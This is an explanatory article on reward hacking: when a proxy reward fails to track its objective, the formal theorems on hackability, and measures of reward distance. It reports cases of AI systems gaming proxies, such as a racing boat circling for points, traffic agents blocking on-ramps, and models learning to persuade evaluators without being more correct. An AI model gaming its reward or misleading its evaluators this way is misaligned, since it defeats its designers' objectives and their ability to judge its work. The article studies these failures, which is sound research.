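# Showing That a Proxy Reward Fails to Track Its Intended Objective, and What Counterexample Tests Cannot Show

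## Proxies, objectives and what a counterexample shows

A proxy reward is a measurable signal that the designers of an AI system use in place of the intended objective, or true reward, which is what they want from the system. They need a proxy because training and grading methods require numbers, and most of what people want from a machine does not come as a number. Examples include points in a game, a benchmark score, the share of software tests that a program passes, and the output of a reward model, which is a model trained on human or AI judgements to score answers.

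Optimising a proxy does not always advance the objective it stands for. A boat in a racing game spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Universities have rejected their most qualified applicants to appear selective and raise their ratings. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists both as unintended results of optimising a proxy. Researchers call such failures reward hacking when they happen in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from a reward signal.

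In hindsight, the boat's score was clearly a bad proxy. A general claim that a proxy fails to track its objective requires more care, because "track" can mean at least five things, and evidence that a proxy fails in one sense may not show that it fails in another.

### Rewards, policies and returns

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward function R gives a number for each state and action. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a string of rewards, and their sum is the return; a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks the later rewards. Chance can enter through the environment or the policy, so the same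 policy may earn different returns on different runs. Comparisons between policies therefore use the average, or expected return:

J(π, R) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The same policy has a second expected return, J(π, P), under a proxy P. Most formal statements about tracking compare the two returns over some set of policies.

Chatbots fit the same framework as a one-step case, where the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the score follows immediately. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) treats training on a reward model this way.

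Writing the intended objective as a function R is an idealisation. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that R for a self-driving car would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic law against one another, and many such factors are hard to measure. The theory assumes that some R expresses what the designer wants. Experimenters avoid this difficulty by choosing an R themselves and withholding it from training.

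### Whether the signal is right, and whether the system follows it

When a system misbehaves, people often confuse two questions. The first is whether the reward signal tracks the objective. This question concerns two functions and can be asked before any training. The second is whether a system trained on the signal pursues the objective, which depends on what the training produced.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the training signal is faulty, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system draws the wrong lesson from its training data. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Its example of misgeneralisation is an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always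 in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The training signal in that experiment was exact, since the agent earned its reward if and only if it collected the coin (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given. During training, it shared the world with an expert bot that visited them in the correct order. At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited them in a wrong order. The agent could still get around obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert and kept receiving negative reward, even though its observations included its past reward. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot,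 which the paper counts as a failure of capability rather than of goal.

The proxy score helps show which failure has occurred. With the anti-expert, the reward fell as the behaviour went wrong, so it correctly reflected the failure. In reward hacking, the score stays high or climbs. Another check is to hold the reward fixed and vary the training. Shah and colleagues built a grid world with apples (+1), monsters (−1 on collision) and shields that protect against monsters but earn no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes did not. Nothing else differed, so the fault lay in the narrow range of training situations.

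Good behaviour is weak evidence that a proxy reward tracks its intended objective, because the two may diverge badly in situations that training never reaches. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats misspecification as a separate error that remains even if the system fully satisfies its training objective. A system can also have a misspecified objective and fail to satisfy it.

A counterexample, in the formal sense, is a pair of policies or outputs that the proxy ranks one way and the intended objective ranks the other way. It is evidence about the proxy alone, so the pair can come from any source, including a tester who writes it by hand.

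### Five standards of tracking

Let Π be the set of policies under consideration. Each of the following is a claim that P tracks R on Π.

- Same ranking: for any two policies π and π′ in Π, J(π, P) > J(π′, P) exactly when J(π, R) > J(π′, R). Skalse and colleagues call such reward functions equivalent.
- No reversed pair: Π contains no two policies with J(π, P) > J(π′, P) and J(π, R) < J(π′, R). In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, P and R are then unhackable on Π, and otherwise hackable. A tie under one reward and a difference under the other is allowed.
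- Same optimal policies: the policies with the highest return under P are exactly those with the highest return under R.
- Bounded regret: every policy that is optimal under P has a true return within some stated amount ε of the best that Π offers. The shortfall is the regret.
- Correlation on a reference distribution: over cases drawn from a stated source, usually the behaviour of a reference policy, the proxy and the true reward correlate at or above a stated level. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of a proxy on this idea.

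These claims differ in what it takes to refute them. "Same ranking" and "no reversed pair" (unhackability) are both claims about every pair of policies in Π, so one reversed pair refutes both. If the proxy ties two policies whose true values differ, that refutes "same ranking" but not unhackability.

A reversed pair far down the ranking does not show whether the optimal policies agree. To refute the claim that they agree, a tester needs a policy that is optimal under one reward but not the other. One way is to find a proxy-optimal policy and any other policy with a higher true return. The same two policies also refute a regret bound of ε if their true returns differ by more than ε. The tester need not know the best policy in Π, because the second policy's true return is a lower bound on the best true return.

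The correlation between a proxy and its objective is an average over a distribution, so no single case, however extreme, contradicts a correlation of 0.8. In practice, only an estimate from a sample can be evidence against it, and that estimate has a margin of error and applies only to the distribution sampled.

Some of the standards imply others. If the rankings agree, there are no reversed pairs and the optimal policies coincide. If the optimal policies coincide, regret is zero. But unhackability implies very little about a proxy's quality. A constant proxy has no reversed pair with any objective, yet it is useless for choosing between policies because it gives them all the same score.

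### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A plan is a fixed choice of rooms to clean, so there are eight plans, including cleaning none. A plan's return is the sum of the rewards for its rooms. If the owner values each room at one point, the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The table compares three proxies with this reward. Skalse and colleagues analyse [1, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 0]. The third, [3, 1, 1], is added here and counts every room but overweights the attic.

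| Proxy | Same ranking | No reversed pair | Same best plans | Largest regret | Correlation over the eight plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | no | no | no | 2 of 3 points | 0.58 |
| [1, 1, 0] | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 points | 0.82 |
| [3, 1, 1] | no | no | yes | 0 | 0.87 |

Under the proxy [1, 0, 0], cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, while the true returns are 1 and 2. The proxy is hackable because it reverses the true ordering of this pair.

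Under [1, 1, 0], a plan with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return, so the proxy is unhackable. To score higher on the proxy, a plan must gain at least one point from the attic and bedroom together, and it can lose at most one point of true return by skipping the kitchen. But cleaning all three rooms and cleaning only the attic and bedroom both get the maximum proxy score of 2, so a robot can maximize this proxy and still leave the kitchen dirty.

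Under the proxy [3, 1, 1], cleaning only the attic scores 3 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 2, which reverses the same pair of plans as before. However, its single best plan is to clean every room, so a robot that optimises it fully does exactly what the owner wants. Both hackable proxies in the table reverse only this pair, out of 28 possible pairs of plans. The counterexample alone therefore does not show whether a robot that fully optimises the proxy will clean every room, as with [3, 1, 1], or may leave two rooms dirty, as with [1, 0, 0].

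The correlations weight the eight plans equally, so each room is in or out of a plan independently of the others. For proxy weights w, the correlation with the true reward is then Σw / √(3Σw²). These values depend on the reference distribution. If the reference robot always cleans either the whole house or nothing, all three proxies correlate perfectly with the true reward, and data from that robot would never reveal a difference between them. Laidlaw and colleagues take the correlation over single states and actions visited by the reference policy, not over whole plans, but the same point applies.

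Small changes in the objective can also make a proxy hackable. If the kitchen's true worth rises from 1 to 1.1, the proxy [1, 1, 0] wrongly ranks the attic alone above the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues find the same sensitivity when a proxy rounds off differences. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable if the rooms are truly worth [1, 1.5, 2]. If they are worth [1, 1.5, 3], it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth 0.5 more.

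All this holds for fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

### What a valid counterexample needs

In a real system, the true return can't simply be looked up, and a claimed reversal can be wrong or irrelevant. One well-supported case comes from a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of a larger number of human-driven ones. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was negative total commute time. Optimising average speed led the autonomous cars to block the highway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway ran freely while cars on the ramps stood still. Over five training runs, the median true reward was about −57,000, with a standard deviation of about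 3,500. A reference policy that imitated ordinary human driving earned about −2,300.

Showing that a proxy fails first requires a reliable way to score outcomes on the intended objective. Here the researchers had written the true reward as a formula, so they didn't have to rely on a judge. Usually the judge is a panel of people or, in many experiments, a gold reward, which is a stronger measure that stands in for the objective. Either can be wrong. In their chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy, and found that with enough optimisation pressure the large one could be hacked too. Such a judge's scores are reliable evidence only for outputs that it judges accurately.

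The difference must also be larger than sampling noise, and for a reversed pair this applies to both the gap under the proxy and the gap under the objective. Suppose returns vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10, and a tester runs each of two policies 100 times. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4, so two equally good policies would show a gap of 2 points or more about one time in six. Searching through many pairs makes false alarms more likely. Fifty policies form 1,225 pairs, and if none of them truly differ, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate still flags about 61. If runs are easy to produce, the tester can easily check a suspicious pair by measuring it again on fresh runs.

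Another consideration is reachability, or whether the system could learn the policies in question. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict here. It treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as just as damaging as the reverse, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy if it is complex. For example, a robot trained to wash dishes will not learn to solve climate change. They make an exception for simple policies of this type, which could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before the true reward starts to fall. Reachability is hard to judge in advance, though, and a tester could wrongly rule out a policy that training does find. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

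Last, the loss in true reward should be large enough to matter. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only when the true returns differ by more than some ε. Laidlaw and colleagues say hacking occurs when the optimised policy gets less true reward than a reference policy the designer could have used anyway. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) find problems with each of the usual measures. Regret measures distance from the best possible outcome, but a system can have high regret and still do good. A reversed pair does not show whether training on the proxy produces a helpful or harmful policy. A reference policy may be very good, so a policy that does worse need not be harmful, and a single threshold cannot separate a slight loss from a severe one.

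They propose two reference values instead. The baseline value is the expected true return if nobody deploys the system, and anything below it counts as detrimental. The orthogonal value is the expected true return of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. (Formally, its states are independent of the true reward and follow the distribution with the shortest description in a programming language.) For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is then η-catastrophic if

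V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In the toy grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a system that produced a value of 3.9 or less would undo at least half of what people had achieved there. The scale is harder to apply outside toy worlds because it requires a prior over what the designer wants and over how things would go without the system. Even so, it seems right that a reversed pair shows only that a proxy diverges from its objective, and that showing the divergence does harm is a separate task.

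### Refuting, confirming and blaming the judge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper built his account of science on an asymmetry. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, experience can never verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counter-instance falsifies it. "P has no reversed pair with R" is a universal statement about pairs of policies, so one reversed pair refutes it. Even a thousand pairs that agree do not establish it unless they are all the pairs there are, as the 28 pairs were for the cleaning robot.

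A counterexample refutes a claim only if it is genuine. Popper distinguished the logic of falsification from its practice and held that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough, since bias and measurement error can produce conflicts that are only apparent. Testing has to stop somewhere, and he thought it stops when researchers agree to accept a particular statement of fact, much as a jury reaches a verdict that a later court may overturn. He also wanted the criteria for refutation set in advance. For a proxy, that would mean choosing the judge and the size of loss that counts before looking at the results. Otherwise a defender can always decide later that the reversal was too small to matter.

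Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, had raised a deeper difficulty, which W. V. O. Quine later extended from physics to all knowledge. A hypothesis implies something observable only together with assumptions about instruments and background conditions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two contrasting cases. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They also postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly lasted until Einstein's general relativity.

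The claim that P tracks R predicts that a human judge will favour the output with the higher proxy score. This prediction also assumes that the judge can tell good work from bad, that the scores are accurate, and that the test ran the intended policies. If the judge favours the other output, the claim or any of these assumptions may be wrong. The judge's reliability is a practical concern because, in one experiment, AI systems became better at convincing evaluators but no better at being right. A judge who can be persuaded this way may report a reversal where there is none, or miss a real one. Similarly, if a benchmark is the judge, a flawed test case can reject correct work and make a sound proxy look bad.

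Refutation is still possible, because a tester can check the suspect assumptions one at a time, with a second independent judge, more time per item, or a rerun in a clean environment. Blaming the judge is reasonable when it leads to a further check that could fail, as the search for Neptune could have. When P and R are both written down, as with the robot, arithmetic shows the reversal, and Duhem's problem reduces to whether R expresses what the designer wants.

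A refutation also applies only to the proxy tested. Designers who find a counterexample usually change the proxy, and the old result does not establish whether the new one is hackable. Take the hackable proxy [1, 0, 0], which wrongly ranks attic alone above bedroom and kitchen together. Adding a point for the bedroom gives [1, 1, 0], which has no reversed pairs. Adding 1.5 points for the kitchen instead gives [1, 0, 1.5], which also ranks the known pair correctly, at 1 against 1.5. But this proxy scores kitchen alone at 1.5 and attic with bedroom at 1, while their true returns are 1 and 2. A test suite made up of past counterexamples would miss this new reversal and pass the proxy.

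Evidence about a successor proxy has to come from new tests or from a proof about the repair itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its theorem's assumptions, the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. It is a weaker guarantee than unhackability, and the repaired proxy may still rank other pairs of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

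## Proofs that some divergence almost always exists

The proxy [1, 1, 0], which rewards the cleaning robot for the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, has no reversed pair with the true reward [1, 1, 1] as long as the robot follows fixed plans, but it has one when the robot can randomise. If the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing, its expected return is 0.9 under both rewards. If it cleans only the kitchen, its return is 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy ranks the attic policy higher and the true reward ranks the kitchen policy higher, so allowing randomised policies makes the proxy hackable without changing either reward function.

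The same thing happens to a proxy that rounds off differences. When the rooms are worth [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] doesn't reverse the order of any two fixed plans. But it does reverse the order of these two robots. One cleans only the kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise cleans nothing, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.8. The other always cleans only the bedroom, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1.5.

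### The theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens far beyond the example. Their result covers every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions and no unreachable states. It concerns stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected return under it. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, every policy with slightly different action probabilities belongs to it too. Theorem 1 is then:

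*If a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set rank all its policies identically.*

The paper's abstract gives a shorter version, in which two reward functions can be unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. This is false because it omits the case where both functions rank policies identically. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change how policies compare. Nor does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel from one move to the next, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same constant. A proxy can therefore look quite different from the true reward and still rank policies the same way. Fewer such proxies exist for the randomising robot. If all three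 rooms are truly worth one point, the only unhackable room weights are three equal positive numbers, such as [2, 2, 2], or three zeros.

### Why a small step is enough

The proof works with visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Expected return is a weighted sum of these counts:

J(π, R) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

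So return is linear in visit counts. For the robot, the visit counts reduce to three probabilities, one for cleaning each room, and the return is the sum of each room's reward times its probability.

Now treat the proxy P and the true reward R as arrows in the space of visit counts. Moving a policy's visit counts in a direction v changes its proxy return by v·P and its true return by v·R. Unless the arrows point the same way, some direction raises the first and lowers the second. To find one, scale both arrows to length 1 and subtract the true reward from the proxy. If the angle between them is θ, moving by the whole of this difference would raise the scaled proxy return by 1 − cos θ, which is positive, and lower the scaled true return by the same amount. A smaller step in the same direction changes both returns in proportion. (Only the parts of the arrows that lie along directions open to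 policies matter, since visit counts must obey the environment's rules.)

Suppose the robot starts by cleaning each room with probability 0.5, then raises the attic and bedroom to 0.51 and lowers the kitchen to 0.46. Its return under the proxy [1, 1, 0] rises from 1 to 1.02, but its true return falls from 1.5 to 1.48, so these two policies are a counterexample. A robot with fixed plans can't take such a small step, because its eight plans are the corners of a cube and it can only jump between corners. An open set contains every sufficiently small step from any policy in it, so it always contains a counterexample of this kind.

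When an environment has several steps, visit counts are not linear in action probabilities. In a hallway, for example, a robot that tosses a coin once and then always goes left or always goes right behaves very differently from one that tosses a coin at every step. Skalse and colleagues therefore prove separately that an open set of policies yields an open set of visit counts. The open set of policies may be only a small patch of the full policy set, but given any two policies, one can shrink the difference between their visit counts until it fits inside the patch. Shrinking changes the size of the return differences but not their signs, so if two rewards agree throughout the patch, they agree on the full set.

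*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers the theorem using gradients, without needing return to be linear in whatever the designer got wrong. The result therefore also covers a simulator that gets the environment's transition probabilities slightly wrong. Unless the simulator ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same return, it puts some pair of policies in the wrong order.

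### Restricting the policies

The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that training tends to discard the rest. Corollary 2 of Skalse and colleagues applies the theorem to the policies whose return is within any ε > 0 of the best, because that set also contains an open set. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], cleaning the attic and bedroom and skipping the kitchen earns the maximum proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2. Always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, and cleaning the attic with probability 0.95, earns a proxy return of 1.95 and a true return of 2.95. Both policies are within 0.05 of the proxy's maximum, but the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. The corollary also covers policies that are almost deterministic, meaning that in every state some action has probability at least δ, for any δ below 1.

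*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same definition of hackability to language models, with expected return averaged over prompts and sampled answers. But there are vastly more possible answers of a few hundred words than parameters in any model, so the policies that a given model can represent form a set of much lower dimension than the space of all policies. Such a set contains no open subset of that space, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it directly. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets without an open subset, one that permits an interesting unhackable pair and one that does not.

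The small-step argument still applies to the model's parameters. If the gradients of the proxy return and the true return are both non-zero at some parameter setting and do not point in the same direction, then some small change to the parameters raises one return and lowers the other. It would be surprising if a learned reward model never produced such a setting, but the theorem does not prove that one exists for a particular model and proxy.

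For any finite set of policies that meets one condition, however, and for any reward function, Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial reward function is unhackable with respect to the original without ranking the policies identically. The proof gradually turns the original reward into its negative and stops just before the order of any two policies reverses. At that point the two policies tie, which does not count as a reversal. With the robot's fixed plans, suppose the weights start at [1, 1, 1] and the kitchen's weight is lowered. No pair of plans reverses on the way down to 0, where the proxy gives a clean kitchen and a dirty one the same reward. Below 0, it gives the dirty one more. So [1, 1, 0] is the last unhackable proxy on this path.

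The original theorem required only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this condition is too weak, because the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. If they do, every non-trivial reward function ranks the policies in one of two opposite orders, so any other such function either agrees with the first completely or reverses it. Any two points lie on a line, so the original theorem fails for every set of exactly two policies with different returns. The paper calls the error minor, which seems fair because few realistic sets of policies have collinear visit counts.

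Knowing that an unhackable proxy exists doesn't help a designer much, because the designer has to find it without knowing the true reward. It can also be hard to choose which distinctions a proxy ignores. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues find that any reward function that gives three of the policies equal returns must give the fourth the same return. A designer who wanted to ignore the differences among those three would also lose the distinction between them and the fourth.

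Another option is to shrink the set of policies until a guarantee can be proved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves its repaired proxy unhackable on a set containing only the reference policy and that proxy's optimal policy. The guarantee applies to the final policy if training reaches the optimum, but not to any of the policies in between.

### How large the loss can be

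Theorem 1 gives no lower bound on the difference in true return within a reversed pair. Two economic models give conditions under which optimising a proxy causes a substantial loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with L attributes that a person cares about, such as the quality and diversity of a website's content. The person's utility increases with each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs among them, and each has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. If optimisation of the proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

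Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can fall below 0, the best state has each attribute at 5, for a utility of 20. Maximizing the proxy puts revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a utility of about 14.1. A site that began with revenue and engagement quality at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a utility of 18, would end up worse off.

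That loss is bounded, at about 29 per cent of the best utility, but the main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows that optimisation can push utility below any given level when two conditions hold. First, for every utility level, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low lower bound.

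The loss of utility depends heavily on the floor, the lowest value the omitted attribute can reach. Suppose two attributes x and y have a sum of at most 0, and utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so that shortages do increasing harm as they deepen. The best state is x = y = 0, with utility −2. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x drives y to its floor. With a floor of −1, utility ends at about −3. With a floor of −5 it ends near −148, and with a floor of −10 near −22,000. The theorem is therefore most relevant where the proxy omits something people can't do without and nothing else prevents it from running out.

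Changing the model's assumptions can remove the loss. If the system must leave the omitted attributes as it found them, a suitable proxy equals true utility in every state the system can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can steadily improve true utility by repeatedly rewriting the proxy around the attributes that currently matter most. This requires that the system change the world slowly relative to the updates and never destroy resources without increasing the proxy. If the system might destroy resources without increasing the proxy, the only strategy that guarantees no loss is to switch it off at once.

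Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume a less single-minded system. Work has N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers K of them, with K smaller than N. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, each with diminishing returns. Its behaviour is partly driven by the evaluation and partly by the designer's true objective, which it has partly absorbed. A number λ between 0 and 1, the alignment gap, sets the balance. If dimension i has true weight wᵢ and reward weight rᵢ, the system acts as if its weight were

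- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, if the evaluation covers the dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ, if it does not.

Suppose there are two dimensions and the evaluation covers only the first. Both true weights are 1, the reward weight is 1 and λ is 0.5, so the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. If quality is the square root of effort, the best division of effort is in proportion to the squares of the weights. The designer would want a 50/50 split, which gives a true value of √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.414. The squares of the effective weights are 1 and 0.25, so the system splits its effort 80/20, which gives √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.342. This large shift in effort lowers the true value by only about 5 per cent, because the first units of effort on the unevaluated dimension are the most productive and the system still supplies them.

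Wang and Huang prove that the system never puts more than the ideal effort into an uncovered dimension. They also claim that true value always falls strictly below the best attainable value. This second claim holds only if the ideal plan assigns some effort to an uncovered dimension. If it assigns none, the system and the designer can choose the same division of effort, and no true value is lost.

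Two of the paper's further claims fail in this simple case. One is that a covered dimension gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. If the reward weight drops from 1 to 0.9, the system still gives the first dimension about 78 per cent of its effort, well above the ideal 50. Wang and Huang also argue that the severity of hacking grows "structurally and without bound" in AI agents that use many tools, because quality dimensions multiply as tools interact and evaluation can't keep up. The table extends the square-root example to many dimensions and gives the loss as a share of the best attainable value. Every dimension has true weight 1, and those the evaluation covers have reward weight 1.

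| Share of dimensions evaluated | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Limit as λ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5% | 23% | 29% |
| 1/3 | 6% | 31% | 42% |
| 1/10 | 4% | 42% | 68% |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 23% | 90% |

As coverage falls with λ at 0.5, the loss peaks at about 6 per cent and then shrinks towards zero. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, the system spreads its effort nearly as the designer would. The loss is nearly total only when the system has absorbed almost none of the true objective. Falling coverage alone does not make hacking worse, so the argument about tools also needs a reason to expect a large λ.

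Wang and Huang's result also depends heavily on the requirement that K be smaller than N. They treat a single overall score as covering one dimension, however sophisticated the model that produces it. But a single score can depend on every dimension of quality. A score that exactly equalled the true value would still be one number, and a system that optimised it would divide its effort perfectly. Their model describes evaluations that leave out some dimension of quality, and whether a given evaluation does so is an empirical question.

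### What existence leaves open

Under Theorem 1, harmless proxies and terrible ones both count as hackable. Consider the proxy [1, 1, 0.999] for a robot whose rooms are each worth 1 point. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.9995, scores higher under the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen (0.9995 against 0.999) but has a lower true reward (0.9995 against 1). The proxy is therefore hackable, even though the robot that maximises it cleans the whole house. When this proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order, their true rewards differ by no more than 0.001 points. Under the proxy [1, 0, 0], the difference can be almost 2 points.

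A definition that ignores small reversals separates these cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives such a definition for inaccurate simulators, acknowledging that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. It counts a reversal only if the two policies' returns differ by more than ε both in the simulator and in reality. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and, for every state and action, the simulator's next-state distribution is within 0.01 of the real one in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event). Then no reversal larger than 1 point exists if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most 11 steps. The bound is tight, and over longer horizons small errors can add up to larger reversals.

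A proxy can be hackable even if training on it never lowers the true return. Suppose the robot starts with probability 0.5 for each room and follows the gradient of the hackable proxy [1, 1, 0]. It raises the probabilities for the attic and bedroom to 1 and leaves the kitchen at 0.5, so its true return rises from 1.5 to 2.5 without ever falling. Reversed pairs exist throughout the space, but training doesn't move from the better policy to the worse one in any of them.

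A limit on time can change this. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses optimisation by steepest ascent in the space of visit counts. The path runs parallel to the proxy reward until it hits a boundary of what is feasible, then follows the proxy as closely as that boundary permits. Suppose the kitchen is really worth 3 points, the robot has time for 1.5 rooms on average, and it starts with probability 0.25 for each room. The probabilities for the attic and bedroom first rise together to 0.625, which raises the proxy return from 0.5 to 1.25 and the true return from 1.25 to 2. The robot is now out of time, so it can gain proxy reward only by taking time from the kitchen. It ends with probabilities of 0.75 for the attic, 0.75 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. The proxy return has risen to 1.5, but the true return has fallen to 1.5. If the kitchen is worth 1 point instead,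 the second stage leaves the true return unchanged. This fits the paper's finding that a drop in true return is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small. The angle is about 65 degrees when the kitchen is worth 3 points and 35 degrees when it is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues concede that although unhackability guarantees that no hacking will occur, hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call for extensive experiments on when hacking happens and how badly. Elsewhere in the same paper they argue that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. It is plausible that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, but it doesn't follow that they can't be safely optimised, since the robot still ends up cleaning the whole house under [1, 1, 0.999]. Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend using a learned reward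 to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

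## Measuring how far two reward functions disagree

Almost every imperfect proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, so designers need to know how much performance on the intended objective they could lose by following a given proxy. Researchers have built measures of distance between reward functions to estimate this loss. A useful measure is larger the more they could lose.

Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between two functions' values, fails as a measure of disagreement even in a very simple setting. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions with true rewards (0, 1, 2). The proxy (0, 10, 20) is about 20 away from the true reward, yet it ranks the actions, and all random mixtures of them, as the true reward does. The proxy (2, 1, 0) is only about 2.8 away but reverses that ranking. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out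 in *STARC* that rescaling alone can make the distance between two equivalent rewards arbitrarily large and the distance between two opposite rewards arbitrarily small.

### Changes that leave the ranking alone

A better measure ignores differences that make no difference to policies. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other. (Rewards may now depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a.)

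- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping, introduced earlier, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case.
- Redistribution over next states changes how an action's reward depends on what happens next but keeps its average. A ticket that pays 10 points one time in ten can become a sure payment of 1 point. Impossible transitions have no weight in the average, so their rewards can take any value.

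Shaping can change individual rewards a great deal. For example, suppose a robot starts in a hall and can walk through a corridor to a charging dock, with γ = 0.9 and Φ equal to 5 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. Entering the corridor adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. Leaving it subtracts 5 points, which discounting reduces to 4.5 if the robot leaves on the next step. A robot that stays in the corridor forever loses 0.5 points a step, which also totals 4.5 after discounting. So the two reward functions differ by up to 5 points on a single move, but every policy has the same return under both.

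### STARC in three steps

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of measures that remove these irrelevant differences before comparing two reward functions. They all use the same three steps.

**Canonicalise.** Replace each reward function with one representative of all the functions that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues give a simple way to do this. Fix any policy π, let V(s) be its expected return from state s, and compute

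c(R)(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π throughout. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the shaping terms cancel. Averaging over next states removes redistribution.

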